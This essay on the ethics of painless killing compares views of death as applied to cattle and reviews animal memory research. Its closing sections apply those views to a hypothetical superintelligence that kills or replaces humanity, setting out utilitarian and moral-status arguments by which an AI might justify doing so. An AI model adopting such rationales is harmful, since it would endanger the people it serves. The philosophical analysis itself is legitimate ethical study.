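In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) showed crows a box with food in it, let them choose from five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the box ten minutes after that. The crows picked the tool that suited the box they had seen. A general liking for tools wouldn't explain this choice, though a learned link between each box and its tool might. The researchers acknowledge that after two decades of research there is still no consensus on whether animals plan for specific events.

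Lind's explanation supports Belshaw's view more than McMahan's. A raven that keeps a bottle cap because it likes bottle caps needn't want any future for itself. But McMahan counts lasting desires and memories as ties to the future, and an animal that learns by association has both. Lind says animals remember such associations for a very long time. So even if cattle learn only by association, the ties that matter to McMahan could last for years.

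### The animals people eat

The best experiments are on animals that few people farm. Zentall discusses jays, pigeons, rats, apes, dogs and dolphins, among others, but cites no study of pigs, cattle, sheep, hens or fish.

Researchers have tested pigs' memory by letting them explore objects. *Potential improvements of the cognition of piglets through a synbiotic supplementation*, a study of a food supplement, used a simple version of this test on 16-day-old piglets. Each piglet spent ten minutes with two similar objects, returned to its pen for 50 minutes, and was then given one familiar object and one new one. The researchers took more time spent on the new object as a sign of memory. But a piglet can find an object familiar without recalling when it encountered it. Kouwenberg and colleagues used a better test on miniature pigs in 2009. The pigs took more interest in a familiar object when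 it was in a place where they hadn't encountered it in that setting, so they seemed to remember which object had been where in each setting.

Researchers have also tested pigs with mirrors to look for self-recognition. In 2009 Donald Broom and colleagues gave eight pigs five hours with a mirror, then hid a bowl of food behind a barrier, where the pigs could see it only in the mirror. Seven walked round the barrier and found the food, in 23 seconds on average, while pigs that had never seen a mirror looked behind the mirror. In a later experiment, another group found little sign that pigs could do this. Even if pigs can use a mirror to find food, that doesn't show that they recognise themselves.

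The most relevant result for hens concerns self-control. Siobhan Abeyesinghe and colleagues let hens choose between waiting two seconds for three seconds of feeding and waiting six seconds for 22 seconds of feeding. The hens tended to wait for the longer meal, but the extra wait was only four seconds, so the result provides little evidence about whether they can anticipate events a month away. In discussing birds' memory of past events, *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on chickens, cites experiments on pigeons and scrub-jays. Chickens form some lasting attachments. Chicks memorise the first moving object they see and prefer it afterwards, and *Sophisticated Fowl* describes this memory as more robust than ordinary learning.

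Keith Kendrick and colleagues reported in 2001 that sheep could learn the faces of 50 other sheep and still recognise them after two years. Cattle can remember the link between a visual signal and food for about a year, and people who keep cows see them gather at the gate before milking. Nobody seems to have given cattle or sheep a test like the jays' or the ravens'. *Horses wait for more and better rewards* reports that, in a related test, horses will wait for better food.

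Farmed salmon learn to gather at a light that signals food, which shows that they can anticipate a meal by a few minutes at most. The most surprising result in fish comes from the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off others. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues marked the throats of four of them, and three scraped the mark off after seeing it in a mirror. Inferring anything about salmon or cod from this would be rash. The evidence is better for cuttlefish, which people eat. They pass tests based on the jay experiment, and *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* reports that old ones do as well as young ones.

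Researchers have hardly looked at whether cattle have a sense of the future, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that they have none. Zentall notes that the brain circuits that support episodic memory in people have clear counterparts in other animals, especially other mammals. If rats can replay recent events, it would be a little surprising if cattle could not. But this is a guess about one mammal based on another, and rats haven't been shown to look years ahead either.

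### How much connection is enough

Better experiments could show how long a steer remembers its companions, but not how much that memory should count. Even if we knew that a sheep remembers 50 faces for two years and that a jay stores food for the next morning, we would still have to decide which animal is more closely tied to its future, and whether to give it a weight of 0.05 or 0.5 in McMahan's calculation. We have no common scale for the duration and the richness of a mental life, and nothing in an animal's behaviour shows how far weak ties should reduce the importance of its death.

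It is easier to measure how long the ties last. If the coming year has the weight of 0.6 we gave it, the steer's interest in living exceeds the diners' 1.5 units once its ties last more than three months. The evidence suggests that cattle keep some memories for more than a month. If they forgot everything sooner, that would favour the diners. But if the memories that last are few and faint, the weight may be much lower than 0.6.

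Researchers also haven't agreed on any sign of conscious recollection that doesn't involve language, which *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* calls an "intractable barrier" to proving it. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that people use full episodic memory when they take tests modelled on the animal ones. That makes it a bit more likely that jays do too. But people may think back to the event because they can, while an animal may solve the problem some other way.

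Proof that cattle have no episodic memory would not show that they lose little by dying. The psychologist Endel Tulving studied a man known as K.C., who after a motorcycle accident could not remember any event in his own life or imagine his future. He kept his general knowledge and a recognisable personality, and few people would say that he had little to lose by dying. Belshaw can explain this by saying that K.C. had wanted a future before the accident, and McMahan can cite the beliefs and traits that lasted. But cattle may have lasting traits too, so on McMahan's view a lack of episodic memory can't by itself make their psychological ties to their future negligible.

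The findings that would matter most are different for each view:

| View | What would move it |
|---|---|
| Epicurean | Nothing about the animal's mind |
| Belshaw | An animal that provides for a later stage of its life because it wants to have that life |
| Velleman | An animal that compares long stretches of its life and cares which it gets |
| Deprivation | Only whether its remaining life would be good, and how long it would last |
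| McMahan | How many memories, desires and attachments last, and for how long |
| Singer in *Practical Ethics* | An animal that knows the past or future it has in mind is its own |
| Regan | Memory and anticipation in animals he left in doubt, such as fish |

The hens already raise a small problem for Velleman, because a hen that waits for the longer meal seems to prefer more good moments to fewer. He could reply with Lind's explanation that the hen has come to like one key more than the other and is choosing between keys. This reply would be less convincing if a hen or a steer gave up something good today for several better days next week, without having learned to do so from earlier rewards.

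Belshaw's view would be hard to refute by experiment. He could dismiss the jays' storing of food for breakfast as he dismisses birds' preparations for winter, since the jays may want the food without wanting to be alive in the morning. An animal would have to show that it cares about its life beyond its next few needs, and it isn't obvious how it could do that without speaking.

### The benefit of the doubt

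If we can't tell whether a steer is aware of its future, perhaps we shouldn't kill it. The usual comparison is with a hunter who sees something move in the bushes and shouldn't shoot until he knows whether it is a deer or another hunter. Singer reasoned similarly when he suggested giving chickens the benefit of the doubt about self-consciousness.

The argument holds even if self-consciousness is unlikely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that cattle live almost wholly in the present, so that the weight for their ties is only 0.005, and a 10% chance that it is 0.3. The steer's interest in living is then 0.9 units in the first case and 54 in the second. If we multiply each figure by its probability and add the results, the steer's interest comes to 6.2, about four times the diners' 1.5. The diners' interest would be greater if we counted only the likelier case, or if the chance of stronger ties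 were below about 1%.

The obvious objection to this reasoning is that if a remote possibility counts whenever enough is at stake, we may have to stop eating nearly everything. Farmers kill a great many insects to grow lentils, for example, and there is some chance that insects have a sense of the future. The probabilities are also guesses, so someone can get almost any answer by choosing different ones.

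This is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, but not to treat cattle and insects alike. We have better grounds for suspecting foresight in cattle, which are mammals with brains built much like a rat's, and an insect with three weeks to live has little to lose in any case. Caution also requires little sacrifice when giving up beef only makes dinner slightly less enjoyable. It would be harder to defend if people needed to eat cattle to survive, or if there were a strong reason to keep creating happy cattle, as the total view holds.

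The rule of preferring the simpler explanation favours Lind's account of the ravens, but it doesn't conflict with caution. It is a rule for drawing conclusions from experiments, and it doesn't settle what risks a farmer may take. Similarly, the hunter shouldn't fire even if he is right to think that the noise is probably a deer.

The comparison with the hunter fails in one respect, because the hunter can find out whether there is a man in the bushes by looking. Even if we knew everything about the steer's memory, much of our doubt would remain, because we would still disagree about how much weak ties to one's future matter. Someone can be cautious about this too, by giving some credence to each of the rival views of death. But he would then be guarding against an ethical mistake, which more experiments on cattle would not help him avoid.

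By the standards of *Practical Ethics*, a farmer who kills his steer without knowing whether it is self-conscious is reckless, but he wrongs the steer only if it is self-conscious. Similarly, a hunter who fires into the bushes and hits nobody has been reckless but has no victim.

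## What each view says of a superintelligence that painlessly kills humans

The 40-year-old in our example can tell us his plans, so we don't need an experiment to know that he has a sense of his own future. If the victims are human adults, we can put aside the doubts about memory and foresight and see what else each view depends on.

Suppose the killer is a superintelligence, meaning an artificial system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. It has treated people well, and they die in their sleep without warning or pain. There are three cases to compare:

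1. One person replaced. The superintelligence kills the 40-year-old, whom nobody is left to mourn, and creates a new person who is just as happy for the forty years he would have had.
2. Everyone killed. It kills every human being, and nobody takes their place.
3. Everyone replaced. It kills every human being and creates artificial minds that have better lives.

In the first and third cases, the newcomers can exist only if the humans die. Otherwise the superintelligence could have had both the humans and the newcomers, like the farmer who could have sent his steer next door.

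The man loses 1,200 units of good life by dying. On McMahan's account, which discounts the loss for imperfect ties to the future, his interest in living on is 960. Both figures depend on how long he would have lived and how good those years would have been, and the second also depends on how closely he is tied to them. Neither figure depends on who kills him, so a superintelligence takes as much from him as a human poisoner would. Its superiority can matter only by giving it more to gain from his death or, on some views, by making its interests count for more than his.

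| View | Are the victims wronged? | World worse if one person is replaced? | World worse if everyone is killed? | World worse if everyone is replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epicurean view | Not by being harmed | No | Only if the missing future generations count | No |
| Belshaw and Velleman | Adults can be; babies are not (Belshaw) or may not be (Velleman) | Left open | Yes | Left open |
| Deprivation view | Yes, if they have a claim to their future | Left open | Yes | Left open |
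| Total view | No, if only the total matters | No, it is a tie | Yes, far worse | No, it is better |
| Prior-existence view | Nearly: no new life makes up for their loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singer in *Practical Ethics* | Nearly: their desire to live counts against it | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not, if the new lives are much better |
| McMahan | Yes, except perhaps in extreme conditions | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not, if there are enough good new lives |
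| Defence of humane farming | Yes, since its defenders give humans rights | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Animal rights | Yes | Beside the point | Beside the point | Beside the point |

The total view is the most permissive. When the superintelligence replaces the man, 1,200 units are lost and 1,200 are gained, so the slightest convenience to the killer justifies the killing. On the prior-existence view, the newcomer's happiness doesn't count. But the superintelligence already exists, so its pleasure would count if it can feel any, and a large enough pleasure could outweigh the man's loss.

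An Epicurean can condemn the killings only on grounds other than harm, such as a rule that rational agents would agree to live by. But people accept a rule against killing one another partly because each is in danger from the others, and a superintelligence might have nothing to fear from us. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on how humans and conscious software might live together, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that weighing claims by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". The Epicurean could answer that a fair agreement must be acceptable to everyone, however weak, but would then have to explain why the weak should care so much about a rule against killing if being killed does not harm them.

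On McMahan's figures, the man's 1,080 units easily outweigh the newcomer's 1,200 in the first case, because the newcomer's count for only 120. But five full human lives for each person killed would outweigh the loss, and then only the constraint against killing would still protect us. McMahan thinks no constraint is absolute, though he expects that replacing a person will never be permissible in practice. That expectation is reassuring about human killers, who can't create billions of happy lives. A superintelligence perhaps could, so conditions that McMahan regards as extreme might be ordinary for it.

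The argument for humane farming applies least to these cases, because its defenders justify killing an animal partly by the life the practice gave it, and the people here would have been born anyway.

### When everyone dies at once

If we assume for simplicity that all eight billion people have as much to lose as the 40-year-old, then on the deprivation view, killing everyone deprives them of 9.6 trillion units in total. Philosophers who write about human extinction disagree about whether that is the whole loss.

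Some think extinction is bad only because of what happens to the people who die. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, saw nothing bad in everyone freely deciding not to have children, even if that ended the species. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns similarly argues from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism that nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing extinction if it had no unwanted effects on people now alive.

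A sudden, painless extinction involves no fear or pain and leaves nobody to grieve, so on views like these, whether anything bad has happened depends entirely on whether death can harm the one who dies. Someone who accepts the deprivation view will count 9.6 trillion units of harm. An Epicurean who also thinks that only harm to individuals matters has to say that nothing bad has happened. People sometimes find the Epicurean argument consoling when they think about their own deaths, but it is much harder to accept when applied to the death of everyone.

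Others also count the people who would have lived later. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that many think the deaths of billions are only part of what would make extinction so terrible. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that if humanity lasted another ten million years at a steady size, there would be about 500 trillion more people. If each had the 2,400 units of good that our example gives to a full human life, their lives would contain 125,000 times as much good as the living would lose by dying. In an article with Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, Singer called the absence of future generations the worst thing about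 extinction.

Even an Epicurean, who thinks death doesn't harm the person who dies, can agree that human extinction is bad because it prevents future people from existing, since their absence isn't a harm to the dead. He could consistently hold that killing everyone is the worst thing anyone could do, even though it harms nobody.

The South African philosopher David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, so a world without people would be better than this one. But he accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children. In his view, a superintelligence that killed everyone would gravely wrong its victims, even though it left behind a better world.

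In the third case, artificial minds replace us, so there are still future generations. They may carry on our science and perhaps some of our art. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. By that definition, humanity might not die out. The eight billion people killed would still lose the same 9.6 trillion units, whether or not their successors count as human.

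The third case also assumes that the new minds can feel. If they only behave as though they enjoy their lives, then on any view that values happiness, creating them does nothing to make up for killing everyone.

### Making room for happier beings

Philosophers usually bring up the killing of everyone as an objection to negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should only minimise suffering. Painlessly killing every sentient being would prevent all their future suffering, so the theory seems to imply that anyone who could do this should. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) argues that critics who prefer ordinary utilitarianism cannot rely on this objection, because a similar one applies to their own theory.

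In Knutsson's case Suboptimal Earth, somebody can kill all humans, or all sentient beings, and replace them with others, such as sentient machines. Total future well-being would be greater, perhaps only slightly, so ordinary utilitarianism implies that this would be right. In Suboptimal Paradise, nobody suffers any longer, but the theory still implies that we should kill everyone if their successors would be a little happier in total. Dale Jamieson described this problem in 1984, but Knutsson finds that academics have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite the objection to negative utilitarianism.

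One of three utilitarian answers is to accept the conclusion and try to make it sound less terrible. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö writes that if we could replace humans with wiser and more peaceful beings who had far better lives, we should step down in their favour. He imagines a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot. But Tännsjö writes of replacing people and, as far as Knutsson knows, not of killing them. He may have a slow and peaceful change in mind.

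Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues for replacing humanity with artificial successors. He thinks we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we can do so at comparatively little sacrifice to ourselves. Human beings age, fall ill, want things they can't have and are cruel to one another. If we could build creatures without these defects, he thinks the decent thing would be to leave them the planet's resources. He finds it about as plausible that we should replace animals too. But he rules out forcing the change on people who already exist, and nobody would have to commit suicide. People would have fewer children, or none, and the last of them would have their artificial successors for company.

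His principle doesn't support killing the 40-year-old, for whom 1,200 units is not a small loss. It requires the superintelligence only to stop humans from reproducing and let those already alive live out their lives, as a kind farmer might do with a breed of cattle he wanted to replace with a happier one. Many people would object even to this because it would end humanity, even though no one would be killed.

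A different answer is that killing everyone is unlikely to produce the best results in practice. A utilitarian known to be willing to kill everyone will find it hard to get anyone's cooperation, and an attempt to replace us might leave nothing behind or create a great deal of suffering. Some add that an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in the universe will do, so an agent that kills everyone for the sake of its values should expect others to kill for the sake of theirs.

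These are good reasons for a human being, but a superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation and might have better grounds for confidence in its plans. Knutsson describes several ways a system with utilitarian values could come to kill us. It might use up the resources we need to live, turn us into raw material for happier beings, or remove us before we could interfere. He thinks a careful, peaceful approach is plausibly best for a utilitarian, but that killing us could be optimal for an agent that someday became confident enough in its plans.

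The last answer relies on Hare's advice to live by firm moral rules because we often calculate consequences badly. On this view, a person of good character would never consider killing everyone. Knutsson replies that the killing would still be right by the utilitarian's own test, even if no decent person could do it. Besides, the best habits for most people may not be the best for a dictator who controls the fate of billions, and decisions with enormous stakes are the most likely exceptions to a rule against calculating. The rule suits a superintelligence even less if it calculates better than we do.

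Knutsson prefers negative utilitarianism. He suggests that killing to stop something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots somebody who is about to murder others. Creating more happiness doesn't seem to him a good enough reason for an act as serious as killing. Many people who don't share his theory will agree. This is also an objection to Singer's argument about cattle, in which the farmer kills a contented steer for the sake of a calf that doesn't exist yet.

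### Three ways to rank above us

Many people would answer that humans are persons and cattle are not. In The Irish Times' *Meet the philosopher who thinks AI ought to have the same moral rights as humans*, Will Ratoff of Trinity College Dublin says that one can humanely slaughter a chicken for food but cannot "humanely slaughter" a human being, because of our greater cognitive powers. He infers that an AI with a mind equivalent to ours would be our moral equal, and that permanently switching it off without its consent would be equivalent to murder. But if greater cognitive powers place a human above a chicken, still greater powers might place something above a human.

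Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, sees three ways in which this might happen:

- A being might have far more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality, or the ability to flourish in friendship, work and play.
- It might have some valuable capacity that we can't even imagine. A sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency, and we may be as badly placed to understand whatever raises this being above us.
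- It might not count as one individual. An artificial mind that could split into a hundred copies and merge again would make nonsense of the rule that each person counts for one.

The count matters because it can change whose interest is greater. If a superintelligence would gain 10 units from killing the 40-year-old, its interest is far smaller than his 960. But if it first splits into a hundred copies that each gain 10 units, it is unclear whether we should weigh 10 units or 1,000 against his interest. Schwitzgebel suspects that there may be no determinate answer, and that we might treat such a being as one person for some purposes and as more than one for others.

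Higher status could also multiply the weight of a single being's interests. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a super-patient, and Kagan's graded view allows for one. Suppose a super-patient's interests count ten times as much as ours, as McMahan supposed for illustration that a person's suffering might count ten times as much as an animal's. If it gains 100 units by killing the man, its gain counts as 1,000 and narrowly outweighs his 960. With equal status, it would have to gain more than 960 units to outweigh his.

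A constraint against killing would further raise the benefit needed to justify it. If the benefit had to be five times the loss, the figure we invented for the steer, the super-patient would need to gain 480 units, and the constraint that protects a person is presumably stronger than that. How much higher status changes the verdict therefore depends partly on whether a constraint's strength comes from the victim's own status or from how far the victim ranks below whoever benefits. If it comes from the victim's own status, the man's protection stays the same when a superior being arrives, because his mind hasn't changed.

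The survey by Caviola and colleagues gives slight support to the idea that the victim's own status is what counts, since respondents were about as willing to kill pigs for other pigs as for humans. But they were much less willing to kill humans for pigs than for other humans, so the beneficiaries' status sometimes mattered. The survey didn't cover beneficiaries who rank above humans.

*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* explains the worry. Most of us would divert a runaway trolley from one human towards five sheep. Many of us also kill animals for food and experiment on them for our own benefit. If our higher status makes these things permissible, beings of higher status than ours could infer that they may eat us, experiment on us, and sacrifice many of us to save one of themselves.

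Nicholas Agar concludes that we have good reason not to create superior beings. Ingmar Persson thinks Agar is biased towards humans. Persson says that if morality requires a superior being's life to come before ours, we can't morally object when that being acts accordingly. Agar replies that justice gives priority to the worst off, and that we would be the worst off in a world shared with superior beings. Someone who eats beef can't easily use this reply, because the worst off today are probably farm animals.

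Doubt about moral status can also favour the superior being. Suppose we can rescue either a human or a cognitively superior being, and we don't know whether the superior being has higher status or the same status. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* recommends saving the superior being, since that can't be wrong if the two are equal, while saving the human might be wrong if they are not. The argument works only when we must let one of them die. If we have to kill the human to save the superior being, we risk violating a moral constraint against killing, so both choices carry moral risk.

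Regan's view that all subjects of a life have equal value is safer for humans in our three cases, because the superintelligence is in no danger, and killing people for its own ends or for other minds would treat them as resources. But in his lifeboat case, Regan compared what each individual would lose, and he was prepared to sacrifice any number of those who would lose less. If a superintelligence had thousands of very good years ahead of it, he would apparently have to accept drowning a million humans to save it, even though all of them had equal value.

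### A ceiling on moral status

The standard reply is DeGrazia's suggestion that moral status stops rising once a being is a person. A superintelligence would then have the same status as the 40-year-old, however much more intelligent it was.

One might suspect that humans have drawn the moral line just below themselves because it suits them. Shulman and Bostrom make a related point about mind size. They find it a little suspicious to claim that human-sized minds happen to be the best at turning resources into well-being or moral status. Many of the mental capacities that matter to us could exist in greater degrees, and there is no obvious reason why increases beyond the human level would be irrelevant.

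But *Superhuman Moral Standing* brings out an independent reason to believe in a ceiling. We don't think that people who feel joy and misery more intensely deserve more consideration than calmer people, or that more rational people deserve more than less rational ones. They seem to deserve equal consideration because they all have enough of the relevant capacities. People believed this long before anyone worried about artificial minds, so it wasn't invented to keep humans on top. If having enough is all that is required, a superintelligence with a thousand times as much would not deserve more consideration than we do.

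The threshold view gives humans a better defence than cattle have, provided that cattle fall below the threshold. It doesn't help a newborn or a person whose disability keeps them below it. And a superintelligence might think the threshold lies above us, as some of us think it lies above cattle. We could point out that we can reason about morality, make plans and ask not to be killed, none of which a steer can do. These differences are real, but the dispute is over whether they are enough to put us above the threshold.

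Even a secure ceiling on moral status would not limit the size of the interests on each side. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-patients, which have higher moral status than we do, from super-beneficiaries, which get far more well-being than we do from the same resources. A digital mind might think thousands of times as fast as a human and so have thousands of years of experience in one year. Its designers might let it enjoy things without getting bored. Shulman and Bostrom also imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year.

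If each of those minds enjoyed 30 units a year, as the man does, the energy that gives him 1,200 units over forty years could give them 144,000 in total. Each of them counts exactly as much as he does, but the same energy would produce more good years if it went to them.

Shulman and Bostrom say that if such beings already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to hand over all resources to them and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful, which wouldn't require anyone to kill us. They add that many other moral theories deny this. On those theories, giving away everything one owns may be generous without being a duty, and taking everything from other people may be forbidden however much good it would do. But ordinary principles could still threaten human survival. If digital minds could copy themselves at will, an equal basic income for every person, human or digital, would soon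 fall too low to keep a human alive.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, total utilitarians would get 99.99% of what they wanted. Humans might still get more than 90% of what they wanted, because the total would be so much larger than it is today. A superintelligence that killed all humans to free the last 0.01% would therefore be acting on a very strict form of utilitarianism, with no allowance for being wrong about ethics.

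A similar argument applies to beef. A farmer who let his steers live would lose some income, and his customers would sometimes eat lentils when they wanted beef. That is more than 0.01% of what they want, but it is still much less than what each steer loses by being killed. People who hope that a more powerful being would make such a modest sacrifice for us can hardly call it fanatical to ask the same of themselves.

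### People on an alien farm

The victims in our three cases don't owe their existence to the killer. We can change that by imagining aliens who kidnap some people from Earth and breed from them. The aliens let the offspring live free-range until they are twenty, then kill them for food. The humans could not survive on the alien planet without their keepers. An alien politician who cares about them can campaign either for better conditions and a later age of slaughter, or for an end to the farms, in which case the humans will die out within a generation.

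Some people who eat meat think the politician should choose reform, since life on a good farm seems better than no life at all. They infer that cattle would vote for beef if they could. The case becomes more tempting if the aliens wait until people are sixty to kill them and give them a great deal of freedom until then.

In the units of our example, a person killed at twenty has had 600 units of good and loses 1,800, while a person killed at sixty has had 1,800 and loses 600. Even the person killed at twenty has lived a quarter of a natural lifespan, which is more than the 9 to 15% that beef cattle usually get. So if we would think the aliens monstrous for killing people at twenty, it can't be because they let people live a smaller share of their natural lifespan than we let cattle live.

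The politician's dilemma leaves out the option of feeding the humans without killing them, but only because the aliens won't pay for it, just as Logan's farmer wouldn't raise animals that he couldn't kill. A politician without that option might reasonably vote for better farms, but that wouldn't show that an alien who kills the humans does nothing wrong. McMahan's case of people who are killed at fifty for their organs shows the same thing.

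A more serious objection is that we picture the captives as people like ourselves. Even in prison camps, people have written poems, done physics and looked after one another, and cattle do none of this. If we imagine humans who only sit and chew all day and take no interest in anything or anyone, we may care less whether the farms continue. But this is mainly a reason to think the captives' lives are less good, and so to give each year of them fewer units. It doesn't explain why their keepers may kill them, unless we also think it is permissible to kill a being because its life is dull.

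A superintelligence could use some of the arguments that defend slaughter on farms. The Epicurean argument applies to humans unchanged. So does the argument that a new life makes up for an old one, as long as that argument rests on the total view. The claim that the victims should be grateful for having existed also applies to humans whom the superintelligence has bred, unless rights prevent it. Those who give rights only to humans must explain where they draw the line.

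The defences of painless killing that depend on what the victim's mind is like do not apply to most adult humans. Most adults have the desires that Belshaw requires, can care about their lives as a whole in the way Velleman describes, and have the strong ties to their future that McMahan considers important. This would remain true even if a superintelligence had plans extending for a million years, because none of these three philosophers compares the victim's mind with the killer's. But babies and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities get less protection from these views, and anyone who uses these defences for killing cattle has to accept that or find a further reason to protect these humans.

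A superintelligence also could not use ignorance as an excuse. A farmer may honestly not know whether his steer has any concept of next year, but we can tell a superintelligence that we have one.

### Reasons that a machine might learn from us

A contributor to an internet forum on AI has argued that a superintelligence might justify replacing us with the same reasons we give for ranking humans above animals. We say that we are more intelligent, have richer art and understanding, and are capable of deeper happiness. A system that learned its values from human writing might apply these reasons to possible beings who stand to us as we stand to animals. It would then see little reason to preserve humanity when something better could exist, and would consider every year of delay a great loss.

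Such a system could pass the usual moral tests. It would save a human before a dog and a dog before a mosquito, and its disagreement with us would appear only when it had the power to create something that ranks above us. It might kill humans without setting out to, just as people who plan a hydroelectric dam don't hate the squirrels in the valley or even add up what the squirrels will lose. The contributor claims only that this ranking is a natural way to extend what we say and would be hard to remove completely, not that it is correct. He proposes building systems with a specific commitment to humanity's survival, rather like a government's commitment to its own people.

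The outcome this argument describes is possible, but it is hard to say how likely. Human writing also contains much about equal rights, keeping promises and not sacrificing the few to the many. A system could extend those ideas instead and conclude that neither people nor cattle are there for others to use.

We cannot predict what a superintelligence would do from a theory of the badness of death. If killing us would wrong us, a superintelligence might know this and kill us anyway, as human murderers do. If the total view were true and replacing us would be an improvement, it might still leave us alone because its makers had trained it to. We also cannot protect ourselves just by treating steers better, since a superintelligence might ignore our example. To predict its behaviour, we would need to know what it was trying to achieve, how its makers had trained it and what it was able to do.
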